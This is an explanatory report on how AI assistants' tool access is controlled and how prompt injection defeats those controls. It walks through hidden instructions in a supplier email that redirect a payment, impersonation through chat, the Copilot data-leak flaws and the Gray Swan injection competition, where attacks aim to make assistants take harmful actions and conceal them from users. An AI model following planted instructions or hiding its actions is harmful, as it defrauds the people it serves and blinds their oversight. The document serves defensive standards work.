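# Standards for what AI assistants may access, and whether industry will set them before regulators do

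## What is AI access control, and how does manipulation defeat it?

An AI assistant is a language model connected to tools, which are software functions that let it read a mailbox, search a database, edit a record or send a message for someone. Much of the technical literature calls this an "agent". Access control, which is much older than AI assistants, means deciding which people and programs may use which parts of a computer system. "AI access control" can refer to three different problems, and people who discuss it don't always mean the same one.

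AI access control can mean controlling who may use an assistant, such as which employees have a login or whether customers outside the company can open the chat window. Companies can handle this much as they handle access to any other program. It can also mean controlling what the assistant may reach and do, such as which mailboxes it can read and how large a payment it can set up. Finally, it can mean controlling who may change the assistant's instructions. Officially, that is usually just the developer and the administrator who configured the product, but in practice it can include anyone who can get the model to read their text.

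From here on, the main subject is what an AI assistant can access and who controls its instructions. The two have to be considered together, because an outsider who takes over the instructions can use whatever the assistant can access.

### An assistant in the accounts office

Suppose a company's accounts office uses an AI assistant to read suppliers' emails, look up the matching invoices, keep the supplier register up to date and prepare payments. Each afternoon a clerk looks over the list of payments and releases it to the bank.

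An email arrives that appears to come from the firm that cleans the building. The attached invoice is correct. Below the signature, in white type on a white background, is a paragraph meant for any software that processes the message, stating that the firm has changed banks and that the register should show the new account. When the clerk asks the assistant to deal with the morning's mail, it reads the whole message, including the white text, changes the bank details and prepares the payment. Its summary lists one cleaning invoice, matched and ready. The clerk sees the right supplier and amount and releases the payment, which goes to the attacker.

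Attackers already write similar emails. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, October 2026) reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing messages with hidden instructions, designed to work on both the human reader and the AI assistant. The clerk's failure to notice is realistic too. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that users mostly look at an assistant's final answer, and that the log of its actions is usually too long to check. In one of the paper's test scenarios, a user asks for a summary of urgent mail, and a planted marketing email leads the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user misses the deadline.

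Another attempt on the same office involves nothing hidden. A temporary warehouse worker with ordinary staff access to the chat window types that he is the finance director, that he is travelling, and that a new supplier needs paying before noon. Under the assistant's standing instructions, only the finance director may add a supplier at short notice. The assistant relies on the worker's claim to be the finance director and adds the supplier.

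Both attempts are prompt injection, the use of instructions to manipulate an assistant. The warehouse worker's attempt is direct because he types to the assistant himself. The cleaning invoice is an indirect injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in material the assistant will later read. Indirect injection is harder to police because anyone who can email the company can attempt it.

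### Why the model cannot tell who is entitled to command it

A language model receives the company's standing instructions, the clerk's request, the supplier's email and the result of the last database search as a single stream of text. It then computes a likely continuation one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Developers can label the parts, but the labels are in the same stream, and the model gives them only as much weight as it was trained to. Nothing in the stream establishes who wrote a passage or whether that person has the right to give orders.

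People usually compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types a fragment of a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with "parameterised queries", which send the command and the typed-in value separately so that the database can never interpret the value as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models offer no equivalent way to separate instructions from data. He concludes that prompt injection may never have as complete a fix as SQL injection does.

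That argument is based on how the models work, and he hedges it with "may". Developers have partial defenses. They train models to put the operator's instructions first, they mark outside text as data, and they run filters that look for attacks. These make attacks less likely to succeed but don't stop them all. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model.

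Perfectly separating instructions from data still wouldn't settle the case of the cleaning invoice. Suppliers do change banks, and the assistant's job includes acting on honest notices of a change, but a fraudulent notice can match an honest one word for word. An experienced clerk calls the supplier on the number already in the file, because the email itself can't show whether the sender has the right to make the change.

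Computer security splits her question in two. Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and authorisation decides whether that party may do what it asks. The company's login system had correctly authenticated the warehouse worker, but the assistant relied on his typed claim instead and so applied a sensible authorisation rule to the wrong person. The mix-up is harder to see in the case of the cleaning invoice. The clerk had logged in properly and was entitled to ask for the mail to be processed, but the request to change the bank details came from somebody else.

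Something close to the finance-director trick happened on Instagram in 2026. Attackers asked Meta's AI support assistant to add a new email address to other people's accounts, and the assistant sent a confirmation code and then a password-reset link to that address, according to The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot*. In a filing listed in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices*, Meta put the number of people affected at 20,225. The Decoder's first report treated the cause as prompt injection, but it later reported Meta's own explanation, which was that a faulty recovery tool had sent reset links to unverified addresses. The difference hardly matters for access control, because either way no check outside the conversation stopped a person from taking over an account they didn't own.

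### The confused deputy

This kind of failure is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that turns a programmer's code into something the machine can run. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operating system let it write to files there. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user named Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it, and the billing information was lost.

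No single piece of code was broken. Hardy explained that the compiler "serves two masters", with some authority from Tymshare and some from the user who ran it, and had no way to specify which authority to use for a given write. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that is tricked into using it for someone who lacks it.

Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found them inadequate. The compiler could refuse the name of the billing file, but other files were sensitive too, and some people had good reason to write to the billing file's directory. Tymshare let the compiler declare which authority it was using, but soon found that some programs needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are credentials that each identify one particular file and carry permission to write to it. The user gives the compiler a credential for the output file instead of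 typing its name, and a user without access to the billing file has no credential for it.

The accounts assistant is in the same position as the compiler. It has the company's authority to edit the supplier register and the clerk's authority to process mail, while whoever wrote the white text has neither. But the assistant's problem is worse. The compiler's programmers knew which write was for statistics and which was for the user, so once they had a way to specify which authority each write used, the program could do so every time. A language model has to work out from the text whose wishes it is carrying out, and an attacker can interfere with that process. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, and advises anyone whose system cannot tolerate the remaining risk to consider not using one for that job.

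If the assistant will sometimes be a confused deputy, the harm it can do depends largely on what it has access to at the time. The clerk who tells the assistant to process the mail is delegating some of her own authority to it. She, the assistant and the company are all principals, the parties whose authority a request can carry. In many products, whoever set the product up has already chosen how much authority she passes on. The principle of least privilege is to grant only the access that the present task needs, for only as long as it needs it. Matching an invoice requires permission to read the register, but not to change a bank account. Without permission to change the account, the hidden paragraph would have achieved nothing, however thoroughly it fooled the model.

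Muruaga (2026) bases the design in *Bounded Agents* on this point. He argues that the harm from an injection depends on what the assistant has authority to do, so the problem is one of authorisation as well as of making models harder to fool. The assistant should treat whatever it reads as data, never as permission. David C relays a similar rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model is processing text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Under this rule, an assistant reading the cleaning firm's email could not edit the company's register, because the cleaning firm cannot edit it.

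The drawback in the accounts office is that a person now has to enter genuine changes of bank, which is some of the work the company bought the assistant to avoid. Least privilege is also harder to apply to an assistant than to an ordinary program, because the assistant's steps aren't fixed beforehand. The US standards agency NIST has asked industry whether an agent's permissions should adapt as its circumstances change, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. Permissions that look harmless separately may also be harmful together. In Muruaga's example, an assistant that may both read confidential documents and send external email has enough access to leak the documents.

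### Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2026

Microsoft 365 Copilot, one of the most widely sold workplace assistants, had roughly that combination. It answers questions and drafts documents using an employee's mail and files. In December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three ways to make it send confidential data out of a company. Simonovich works at the security company Cato Networks, whose research team includes the group that found a similar flaw, EchoLeak, in Copilot more than a year earlier.

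The attack began with an email to an employee, who did not have to open it, click on anything or approve anything. When Copilot later processed the message while handling an ordinary request, it could follow the instructions inside, collect information and send it to an outside server. The attack exposed anything the employee had permission to access in Microsoft 365, including emails, documents and financial information, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft had a protection against this specific type of injection, but it did not stop the attacks.

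Of the three flaws, one let data leak through the web addresses of images, another through documents that Copilot generated, and the third through the isolated environment in which Copilot runs code. Microsoft patched one in September 2026 and the other two in November. Cato knew of no attacks on customers. Most of the public detail comes from Cato, which sells AI security products and has an interest in the finding. However, Microsoft itself published the code-environment flaw and rated its severity 8.6 out of 10.

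Authentication worked, because Copilot was acting for a real, logged-in employee. Authorisation also worked, in the narrow sense that Copilot fetched only what that employee could have opened herself. The weakness was in the delegation, because Copilot had the employee's access while it was reading a stranger's email and could also send data outside the company. Closing three of the routes by which data could leave is worth doing, but it does not fix the confusion that led to them, and Cato's researchers expect more such routes as Copilot gains more ways to act.

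### Standards, guidance and regulation

Microsoft's patches protect Microsoft's customers. Requirements that would hold for every vendor come in several forms, which people tend to run together.

A standard is a published set of requirements precise enough that someone can check whether a product meets them. It is voluntary unless a law or a contract makes it binding. The European standards body ETSI has one, TS 104 223, on baseline cyber security for AI models and systems, and David C arranges his advice to match it.

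His article is guidance, meaning published advice that no one can be certified against, though it may be excellent. NIST's planned practical guide on identity and authorisation for agents would also be guidance.

Regulation is law, or rules that a public authority makes under a law, and it binds the companies it covers whether or not they agree. A regulation can specify the technical requirements itself, or state a goal and leave the detail to a standard.

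Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product or organisation meets a standard. Sometimes the vendor does the checking, and sometimes an independent body does. An assessor could test a requirement such as "The payment system shall reject any change to a supplier's bank details that lacks the approval of a named employee, given outside the chat." "Limit what the assistant can do with supplier records" is sound advice for the accounts office, but it gives an assessor little to test.

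## How far do existing identity and permission systems fit an AI assistant?

A company that installs the accounts assistant already has systems that control what its people and programs may do, and extending those would be cheaper than starting again. NIST starts from the same idea. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists existing standards that the agency might demonstrate with agents in its laboratory, including most of the candidates below. OAuth comes first here because several of the others plug into it.

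### An OAuth token for the accounts assistant

OAuth 2.0 lets a program use someone's account on another service without having the password. For example, a person who lets a scheduling app read her online calendar typically approves the request on a login page. The app then receives an access token, which is data that it sends to the calendar service with each request. The token lists scopes, which are labels for kinds of action, such as reading files. OpenID Connect extends OAuth with an identity token that the program can use to check who has logged in.

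Much of this suits an assistant. The clerk doesn't have to hand over her password, and the company can cut off the assistant without locking her out. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, recommend a standard OAuth flow for users who delegate to an agent. In the accounts office it would go like this:

1. The assistant sends the clerk's browser to the company's authorisation server, which is the service that issues tokens. She logs in, ideally with a passkey. The page lists what the assistant wants, namely to view and edit suppliers and to prepare payments, and she approves.
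2. The authorisation server sends a one-time code back to the assistant through the browser.
3. The assistant redeems the code for an access token. To do so it has to prove its own identity, with a credential separate from the clerk's login.
4. The assistant attaches the token to each request it makes to the accounts system, which holds the supplier register and the payment list. The accounts system checks the token, applies its own rules about what the clerk may do, and carries out the request or refuses it.

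The assistant repeats the process for the mail server and gets a separate token for reading the clerk's mail. The clerk does all this once, perhaps months before the cleaning invoice arrives. Access tokens often expire quickly, but the assistant may also hold a refresh token, which it can use to get new ones without asking her again.

Then the email with the white text arrives. The mail server lets the assistant read it because the clerk is allowed to read her own mail. The assistant follows the instructions in the hidden paragraph and asks the accounts system to change the cleaning firm's bank details. The table covers each check.

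| What the accounts system checks | What it finds | Result for the forged change |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry date | The company's own authorisation server issued the token, and it is still valid | Pass |
| Audience (the service the token is for) | The accounts system | Pass |
| Client (the program making the request) | The accounts assistant | Pass |
| Subject (the person it acts for) | The clerk, who may edit suppliers | Pass |
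| Scope (the permitted kinds of action) | View and edit suppliers, prepare payments | Pass |

The accounts system would receive an identical request if the cleaning firm really had changed banks. The white text is only in the model's input, so no check in the accounts system can detect it.

Kasselman and colleagues address one risk of prompt injection by forbidding the model access to the agent's credentials, so that planted text can't get it to reveal them. That protects the token from theft, but this attacker doesn't need to steal it, because the assistant uses it for him.

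The warehouse worker who claimed to be the finance director is much less likely to succeed under OAuth. If the assistant calls the accounts system with a token for whoever is logged in, the token identifies him as the warehouse worker, and the system won't let him add a supplier, whatever he has typed into the chat. This protection depends on how the company sets up the assistant, though. OAuth also allows a program to get a token on its own behalf, and if the assistant uses one such token for every employee, the accounts system can't distinguish the worker from the director.

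### Token exchange and workload identity

An assistant's request often passes through several programs. The assistant calls a tool, the tool calls the accounts system, and the accounts system may consist of a dozen smaller services. If each program passes the clerk's token along, any of them can use it for something else, and so can anyone who finds it in a log file. OAuth token exchange lets a program trade the token it received for a new one meant for the next service.

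Transaction tokens, a newer proposal, tie the replacement to a single transaction. Kasselman and colleagues describe an attacker who finds an access token in a crash report and reuses it with a larger payment amount. Reusing a transaction token this way would fail because the issuer signed the original amount. Transaction tokens wouldn't help with the cleaning invoice, because the assistant puts the attacker's account number into the request before anyone issues the token, and the token would then protect that number from tampering.

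SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) gives each running program, or "workload", a cryptographic identity. SPIFFE software can inspect where and how a program is running before issuing a credential, and it renews credentials often, so a stolen one soon stops working. Kasselman and colleagues treat an agent as another workload, with exactly one identifier. They advise against fixed API keys, a common shortcut, because anyone who copies a key can use it.

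With SPIFFE, the company could distinguish the assistant's actions from the clerk's and shut off only the assistant. But a manipulated assistant is still the same program, on the same machine, with the same key. An inspection might catch altered software, but the white text doesn't change the software.

### Roles, attributes and control catalogues

Role-based access control attaches permissions to roles, such as accounts clerk or finance director, and assigns those roles to people. The company could create a role for the assistant that can read the supplier register but not edit it. This old, well-understood technology would stop the theft, but a person would have to enter suppliers' legitimate changes of bank.

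Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, object that roles can't express conditions such as the time of day or the type of device. Attribute-based access control can, because it decides each request from facts about the person, the resource and the circumstances. In principle, it could enforce the rule the accounts office wants, that the assistant may change bank details only when the new details come from a source the company has verified. But the rule needs an attribute for the source of the details, and nobody in the flow above supplies one. Booth and colleagues say their project might explore tracking prompts and data sources so that policies could use this information.

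The same paper describes Next Generation Access Control (NGAC) as suitable for agents. NGAC is an attribute-based standard that represents users, objects, attributes and policies as one connected graph. It supports delegation directly, and events can change the policy while the system runs. A company might use that to withdraw the assistant's right to edit the register as soon as the assistant opens an email from outside. This is close to the rule of thumb David C relayed, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. Something outside the model would have to report the event. And since the accounts assistant reads outside mail all day, it would rarely have the right to edit.

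Zero trust architecture, which NIST set out in Special Publication 800-207, drops the assumption that a request from inside the company network is safe. A policy engine decides on access from the identity of the requester, the state of its device and other signals, and a separate enforcement point carries out the decision. The design provides a natural place to check each action an assistant proposes, but it still verifies the requester and its circumstances, and both are in order in the accounts office. NIST hasn't settled how zero trust applies to agents, and Booth and colleagues have asked industry.

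NIST's SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls used by US federal agencies, includes a least-privilege control that already extends to processes acting on behalf of users, which describes an assistant fairly well. ISO/IEC 27001 requires an organisation to assess its information risks, choose controls and keep reviewing them, and auditors can certify that it does. Both give a company reason to include the assistant in its access reviews and audit logs, but neither defines what least privilege means for a program whose next step depends on an email it hasn't read yet. NIST's AI overlays for SP 800-53 and the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001 are attempts to make these general controls more specific.

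An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate shows that the company manages security systematically, but it is weak evidence about whether this assistant would have changed the bank details.

### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format that lets assistants find and use tools and data. Whoever offers a tool runs an MCP server, and the assistant connects to it as a client. The 28 July 2026 revision of Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) gives the server the role of the accounts system in the OAuth flow above and makes the assistant the OAuth client.

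When an assistant sends a request without a token, the server refuses it and points the assistant to the right authorisation server. The server should also name the scopes the request needs, so that the assistant doesn't ask for more. The assistant must state which server it wants a token for, and the server must reject tokens meant for other servers. The security rules in Model Context Protocol (2026) also forbid "token passthrough", in which a server relays a client's token to another service. Without these rules, a malicious tool server could collect a token from the assistant and present it to the clerk's mail provider.

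MCP also has a procedure called step-up authorisation. The assistant can start with few scopes. If it later attempts something that needs more, the server rejects the request and lists the missing scopes. The assistant should then return to the authorisation server, where the user can approve them.

The rules are recent. According to the change log in Model Context Protocol (2025), the protocol had no OAuth framework until March 2025. The June 2025 revision required tokens to identify their server, and the November revision added incremental consent. The July 2026 revision mostly closes technical loopholes. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, for example, a client must now check which authorisation server a response came from if the response includes that information.

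The larger problem with building a standard on MCP is that authorisation is optional. A server that runs as a program on the user's computer and connects through standard input and output is not supposed to follow the OAuth rules, and instead takes its credentials from its environment. A product can therefore conform to MCP without meaningful authorisation. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, warns about local agents in particular, because companies often run them under the user's account, with access to everything that account can reach.

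### Four gaps

These systems leave the same four gaps with or without MCP. Permission scopes are too coarse for a single task, people consent before anyone knows the task, agents delegate to other agents, and nobody has to record which text prompted a request.

The MCP specification's example of a scope permits writing files without specifying which ones. The clerk's token has a similarly broad scope for editing suppliers, although matching the cleaning invoice requires no editing. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests allows much finer permissions, such as preparing one payment of up to €600 to one named supplier. Fisher and Galluzzo offer it as a remedy for coarse scopes. They also point to AuthZEN, an OpenID Foundation specification that gives applications a standard way to query an external policy engine. Finer permissions help if someone trustworthy fills in the details,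 but if the assistant does so after reading the morning's mail, the attacker can influence them through that mail.

The timing of consent is harder to fix. Kasselman and colleagues call the task an agent receives, usually in ordinary language, a "mission". They expect a planning step to turn the mission into a list of required permissions before the agent asks for any. That step is probably the hardest part, but they put it outside the scope of their document. Booth and colleagues also leave it open, asking how anyone can establish least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

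The alternative is to ask for permission during the task, as MCP's step-up procedure does. Fisher and Galluzzo compare the result to the trick of bombarding someone with login prompts until she approves one, and expect people to click "allow" out of habit. A second, less discussed problem is that the assistant's token can be expected to keep getting broader over a long session, which is the opposite of least privilege. Under the MCP rules, an assistant requesting new scopes should also request the ones it already asked for, so that it doesn't lose them.

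Kasselman and colleagues add the useful restriction that a click inside the assistant's own window doesn't count as authorisation. The approval has to go through the authorisation server, for instance as a notification on the clerk's phone. The OpenID Foundation has a protocol for such notifications, CIBA, but they concede that it doesn't map well to approvals needed halfway through a task. If the clerk did get a prompt on her phone to approve the change to the cleaning firm's bank details, she would at least have a chance to catch the fraud, but she would still have to think of calling the firm.

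The accounts assistant might hand scanned invoices to a document-reading agent, which then asks a third agent to look up the supplier. The clerk consented only to the accounts assistant. Ibrahim and Li argue that OAuth wasn't designed for this kind of recursive delegation. In their example, a developer's coding agent delegates to a ticketing agent, and the system ends up with several nested tokens whose contents can't be changed after they are issued.

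Token exchange is a partial fit. Under its specification, RFC 8693, a token can list the earlier agents in the chain, but the receiving server is meant to treat that list as information only and to decide on access from the current agent and the token's main fields. The authorisation server decides whether each new token is narrower than the last. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) proposes making narrowing compulsory. In its scheme, a traveller gives a coordinating agent a budget of $5,000 for a trip to Paris, and the coordinator passes $1,500 of it to an agent that reserves flights. Each grant is a signed token linked to the one before, so the airline can check that no agent in the chain passed on more than it had. Subramanian and Sengupta admit that what counts as "narrower" depends on the business.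 Cancelling a token also works reliably only if the airline checks online each time, which slows the transaction.

The final gap is in record-keeping. Kasselman and colleagues say an audit log must record at least the agent, the person it acts for, the resource, the action, the decision, the time, any risk signals, and any later withdrawal of access. After the theft, the accounts office would have a complete and accurate log showing that the assistant, acting for the clerk, changed the cleaning firm's bank details with permission, but the log would not mention the email. They also require enough monitoring to reconstruct what an agent did, so a careful company could store the model's input as well, but the minimum list does not require this. The record would also be more useful if the accounts system could check it before acting than if investigators could only read it afterwards.

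### Drafts for agents

Most of the new work is happening at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, and at the OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and a draft lapses after six months unless someone renews it. Adoption by a working group is a better sign of support, though the group may still change the draft or abandon it.

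George Fletcher told a June 2026 meeting of the OAuth working group that a search with Claude had found 32 drafts on agents and delegation from the previous six months, according to the minutes (IETF, 2026). He called the number overwhelming and asked how the group should choose among them. Microsoft lists token exchange, identity chaining, transaction tokens and several other mechanisms as candidates for delegation, and notes that the debate is not over.

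The draft by Kasselman and colleagues, who work for AWS, OpenAI, Okta and three other companies, has got further than most. The IETF's WIMSE working group, which is extending the SPIFFE approach across different systems, has adopted it. Another draft, *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), lets an application obtain a token for another company's service through the identity provider that both already trust for employee logins. The user doesn't have to log in again for each service, and the employer can control access centrally. For the accounts office, that could move consent from the clerk to the IT department, which knows even less than she does about this morning's task.

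*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an individual submission, adapts the WIMSE draft for platforms that run many agents for each customer. Carleton works at Anthropic.

| System | What it supplies for an assistant | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0, token exchange, Rich Authorization Requests | Limited access without passwords; replacement tokens; detailed permissions | Finished IETF specifications |
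| OAuth 2.1 | Consolidated rules, on which MCP relies | IETF draft, revision 15 (March 2026) |
| OpenID Connect | Proof of who logged in | Finished OpenID Foundation specification |
| SPIFFE | Identity for running programs | Published and widely deployed |
| WIMSE | Program identity across different systems | IETF working-group drafts |
| Role- and attribute-based control, NGAC | Rules about who may do what | Established methods; NGAC is a published standard |
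| SP 800-207, SP 800-53 | Zero trust design; catalogue of controls | Published by NIST |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Security management that auditors can certify | Published international standard |
| MCP authorisation | OAuth rules for connecting to tools | Revision of July 2026; optional |
| *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* | Guide to combining the existing standards | Adopted by the WIMSE group by September 2026, under a new draft name |
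| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | Access through the employer's identity provider | OAuth working-group draft, revision 4 (May 2026) |
| Transaction tokens | Permission tied to one transaction | OAuth working-group draft, revision 9 |
| Workload Authorization Grant | Tokens for platforms that host many agents | Individual draft (August 2026) |

IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts* still lists OAuth 2.1 as unfinished, so even the foundation of MCP's authorisation rules is formally a draft. This probably matters little in practice, since OAuth 2.1 mainly tidies up OAuth 2.0. The documents written specifically for agents are much less settled.

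### Discipline or new primitives?

Fisher and Galluzzo think the problems with agents are mostly old ones. Companies let agents use employees' passwords, store permanent keys in configuration files, grant broad access because it is quicker, and then rely on a person clicking "allow". Security staff have spent decades trying to stop people doing these things with ordinary software. Fisher and Galluzzo think OAuth and SPIFFE already supply the essentials, and that these standards will need to evolve but won't need replacing.

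Kasselman and colleagues likewise avoid defining new protocols and complain that many agent projects reinvent existing mechanisms. In a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues (2025) recommend that companies use strict profiles of existing identity standards and that consumers use the ordinary OAuth consent page. Many of these people build or maintain the standards they recommend, so they know them well but also have an interest in recommending them.

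Ibrahim and Li, who work at Huawei, think that agents need new primitives, or basic building blocks, in the permission system itself. They start from relation-based access control, in which a permission check tests whether a person has the right relation to an object. In their notation, Check(*u*, *ℓ*, *o*) succeeds when user *u* belongs to Users(*o*, *ℓ*), the set of people with relation *ℓ* (say, "editor") to object *o*. They add delegation as another relation, with conditions that the system evaluates at each request. A delegation might expire in ten seconds, or hold only inside the company network.

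A request has to satisfy both the added check and the company's existing rules. An assistant can therefore inherit the clerk's access to documents, minus whatever the delegation excludes, without the company having to rewrite its rules. Each further delegation has to be narrower than the one before. Ibrahim and Li support the design with formal proofs and measurements of the running time it adds on large synthetic models. These are reasonable tests of whether the rules are consistent and fast enough to use, but they don't test the design against an attacker.

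Ibrahim and Li somewhat overstate how rigid OAuth is. A token's contents are fixed, but a company can issue tokens that last only a few minutes, and OpenID's Shared Signals Framework lets services alert each other when a session becomes risky. These measures are probably enough for one assistant working for one clerk, and a company could already fix most of the failures Fisher and Galluzzo describe. The case for new primitives is much stronger when agents delegate work to other agents, especially across company boundaries. The OAuth group seems to recognise this, since charter text on the IETF mailing list includes new mechanisms for "complex delegation" by automated agents.

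The forged change of bank details would succeed under either approach. Under Ibrahim and Li's rules, the assistant would have its own identity, the clerk's delegation would be in force, and the cleaning firm's record would fall within its scope. The company could block the request by excluding bank details from the delegation, but it could also do so with a narrower OAuth scope.

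## Can a standard rely on the model to resist manipulation?

The forged change of bank details passed every permission check in the accounts office, but it would have failed if the model had ignored the white text. A standard could require vendors to use models that ignore planted instructions. That would be the easiest fix for companies that buy assistants, because the model's developer would do nearly all the work. Whether it would be enough depends on how often good models still follow such instructions and how hard the attacker tries.

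### Training and classifiers

Developers usually begin by ranking the sources of instructions an assistant may receive. The developer's own rules come first, then the instructions of the company that set up the assistant, then the user's requests. Text that arrives through a tool, such as an email or a web page, has no authority. To teach this ranking, developers write training examples in which the levels conflict. An example might contain a company's standing instructions, a clerk's request to process the mail, and an email with a planted instruction. The developers want the assistant to process the mail and ignore the planted instruction. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make that response more likely.

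Dziemian and colleagues cite two related methods. StruQ puts instructions and data in separately marked parts of the input and trains the model to follow only the instructions in the instruction part. SecAlign trains the model on pairs of answers, only one of which follows a planted instruction, to prefer the answer that doesn't follow it.

In adversarial training, people or automated tools search for text that still manipulates the model, and the developer adds what they find to the next round of training. The model then gets better at resisting similar attacks. The developer can learn how much this helps against unfamiliar attacks only by testing, because training produces a tendency and nobody can inspect the weights to find a rule the model follows.

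Classifiers are separate models that screen the main model's inputs or outputs. Anthropic describes two in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the report on the model's testing published at release. "Probes" inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. "Auto mode", available in some products, adds a classifier that blocks actions that look dangerous. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft combines hardened standing instructions, spotlighting (a technique that sets untrusted text apart), and a product called Prompt Shields.

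A classifier that blocks actions sits outside the model, as an authorisation gate does. But it makes a learned guess instead of applying a fixed rule, so an attacker can look for text that misleads the classifier as well as the model.

In an accounts office, it is hard to guess which payment instructions are fraudulent. A probe may well catch suspicious text, such as white type on a white background. But an attacker could tell the office about a change of bank in ordinary black type, and a classifier strict enough to block that message would also block honest notices.

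### The Gray Swan competition

The most detailed public evidence on trained resistance to manipulation comes from a competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. Gray Swan AI, a company that sells attack testing, ran it over three weeks with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Of those attempts, 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded.

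In each scenario, the attacker controlled one piece of text, such as an email, a code comment or a web advertisement, that an assistant would read during an ordinary task. The assistant had one turn, in which it could use its tools several times. To win, the attacker had to get the assistant to take a specified harmful action without giving the user any sign of it in its final reply. In most scenarios, software checked the action and a language model scored the reply.

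The headline rates count a harmful action only if the model's reply also conceals it, so they are lower than the rates of harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the worst result, at 8.5%, but it took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best result, at 0.5%, but fewer than a quarter of its harmful actions passed the concealment check, which implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. Unconcealed actions can also lose a company money, although an honest reply at least gives the clerk a chance to stop the payment.

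The success rate also depends on which attempts are counted. Participants could try an attack privately and submit it for judging only if it seemed to have worked. They submitted about 68,000 attempts, of which nearly 13% succeeded. The 3.2% figure counts every private try as a failure unless the participant submitted it and won. Even when few attempts succeed, a model can be vulnerable in many scenarios. At least one attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results by model, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

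Manipulation succeeded in 4.8% of attempts against assistants that call tools, the group that includes the accounts assistant. The rate was 3.1% for assistants that operate a computer through screenshots and mouse clicks, and 2.5% for those that write code. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that the coding rate was lower partly because they built the coding scenarios from real transcripts, which may look more like the models' safety training data.

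After the competition, researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks against every model. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. One group of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. A test built from attacks on weak models will therefore make a strong model look more secure than it is, and an attacker who beats the strongest model can probably reuse the attack against almost any other model.

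The attackers knew more than a stranger emailing a company would. They saw the whole conversation so far and the exact action they had to cause, down to the details of the tool call. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn. They also asked vendors to switch off filters and ran most of the models without "thinking", the written reasoning a model can produce before it answers. Both choices probably raised the rates.

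However, the attackers couldn't follow up on a reply the way a patient fraudster would, and persistence can matter a great deal. VentureBeat reports that when the testing company Promptfoo tried to "jailbreak" GPT-5.2 (talk it out of its safety rules), the success rate rose from 4.3% to 78.5% over several turns. That was a different kind of attack on a different test, so the figures don't apply to injection.

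Anthropic proposed the competition, several developers sponsored it, and employees of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic co-wrote the paper. But participants didn't know which model they were attacking, and the organisers gave the full data to the British and American government institutes that test AI.

### Scores in 2026

Later models do much better. In early 2026, Gray Swan, the two government institutes and several developers built a new benchmark with 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks, selected because they worked across many models. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts. Anthropic ran the tests itself, including those on competitors' models.

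| Model | Developer | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

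The Fable 5 figure comes from Anthropic's chart as reproduced in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. With a single attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5, 0.5% for Opus 4.8 and 3.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

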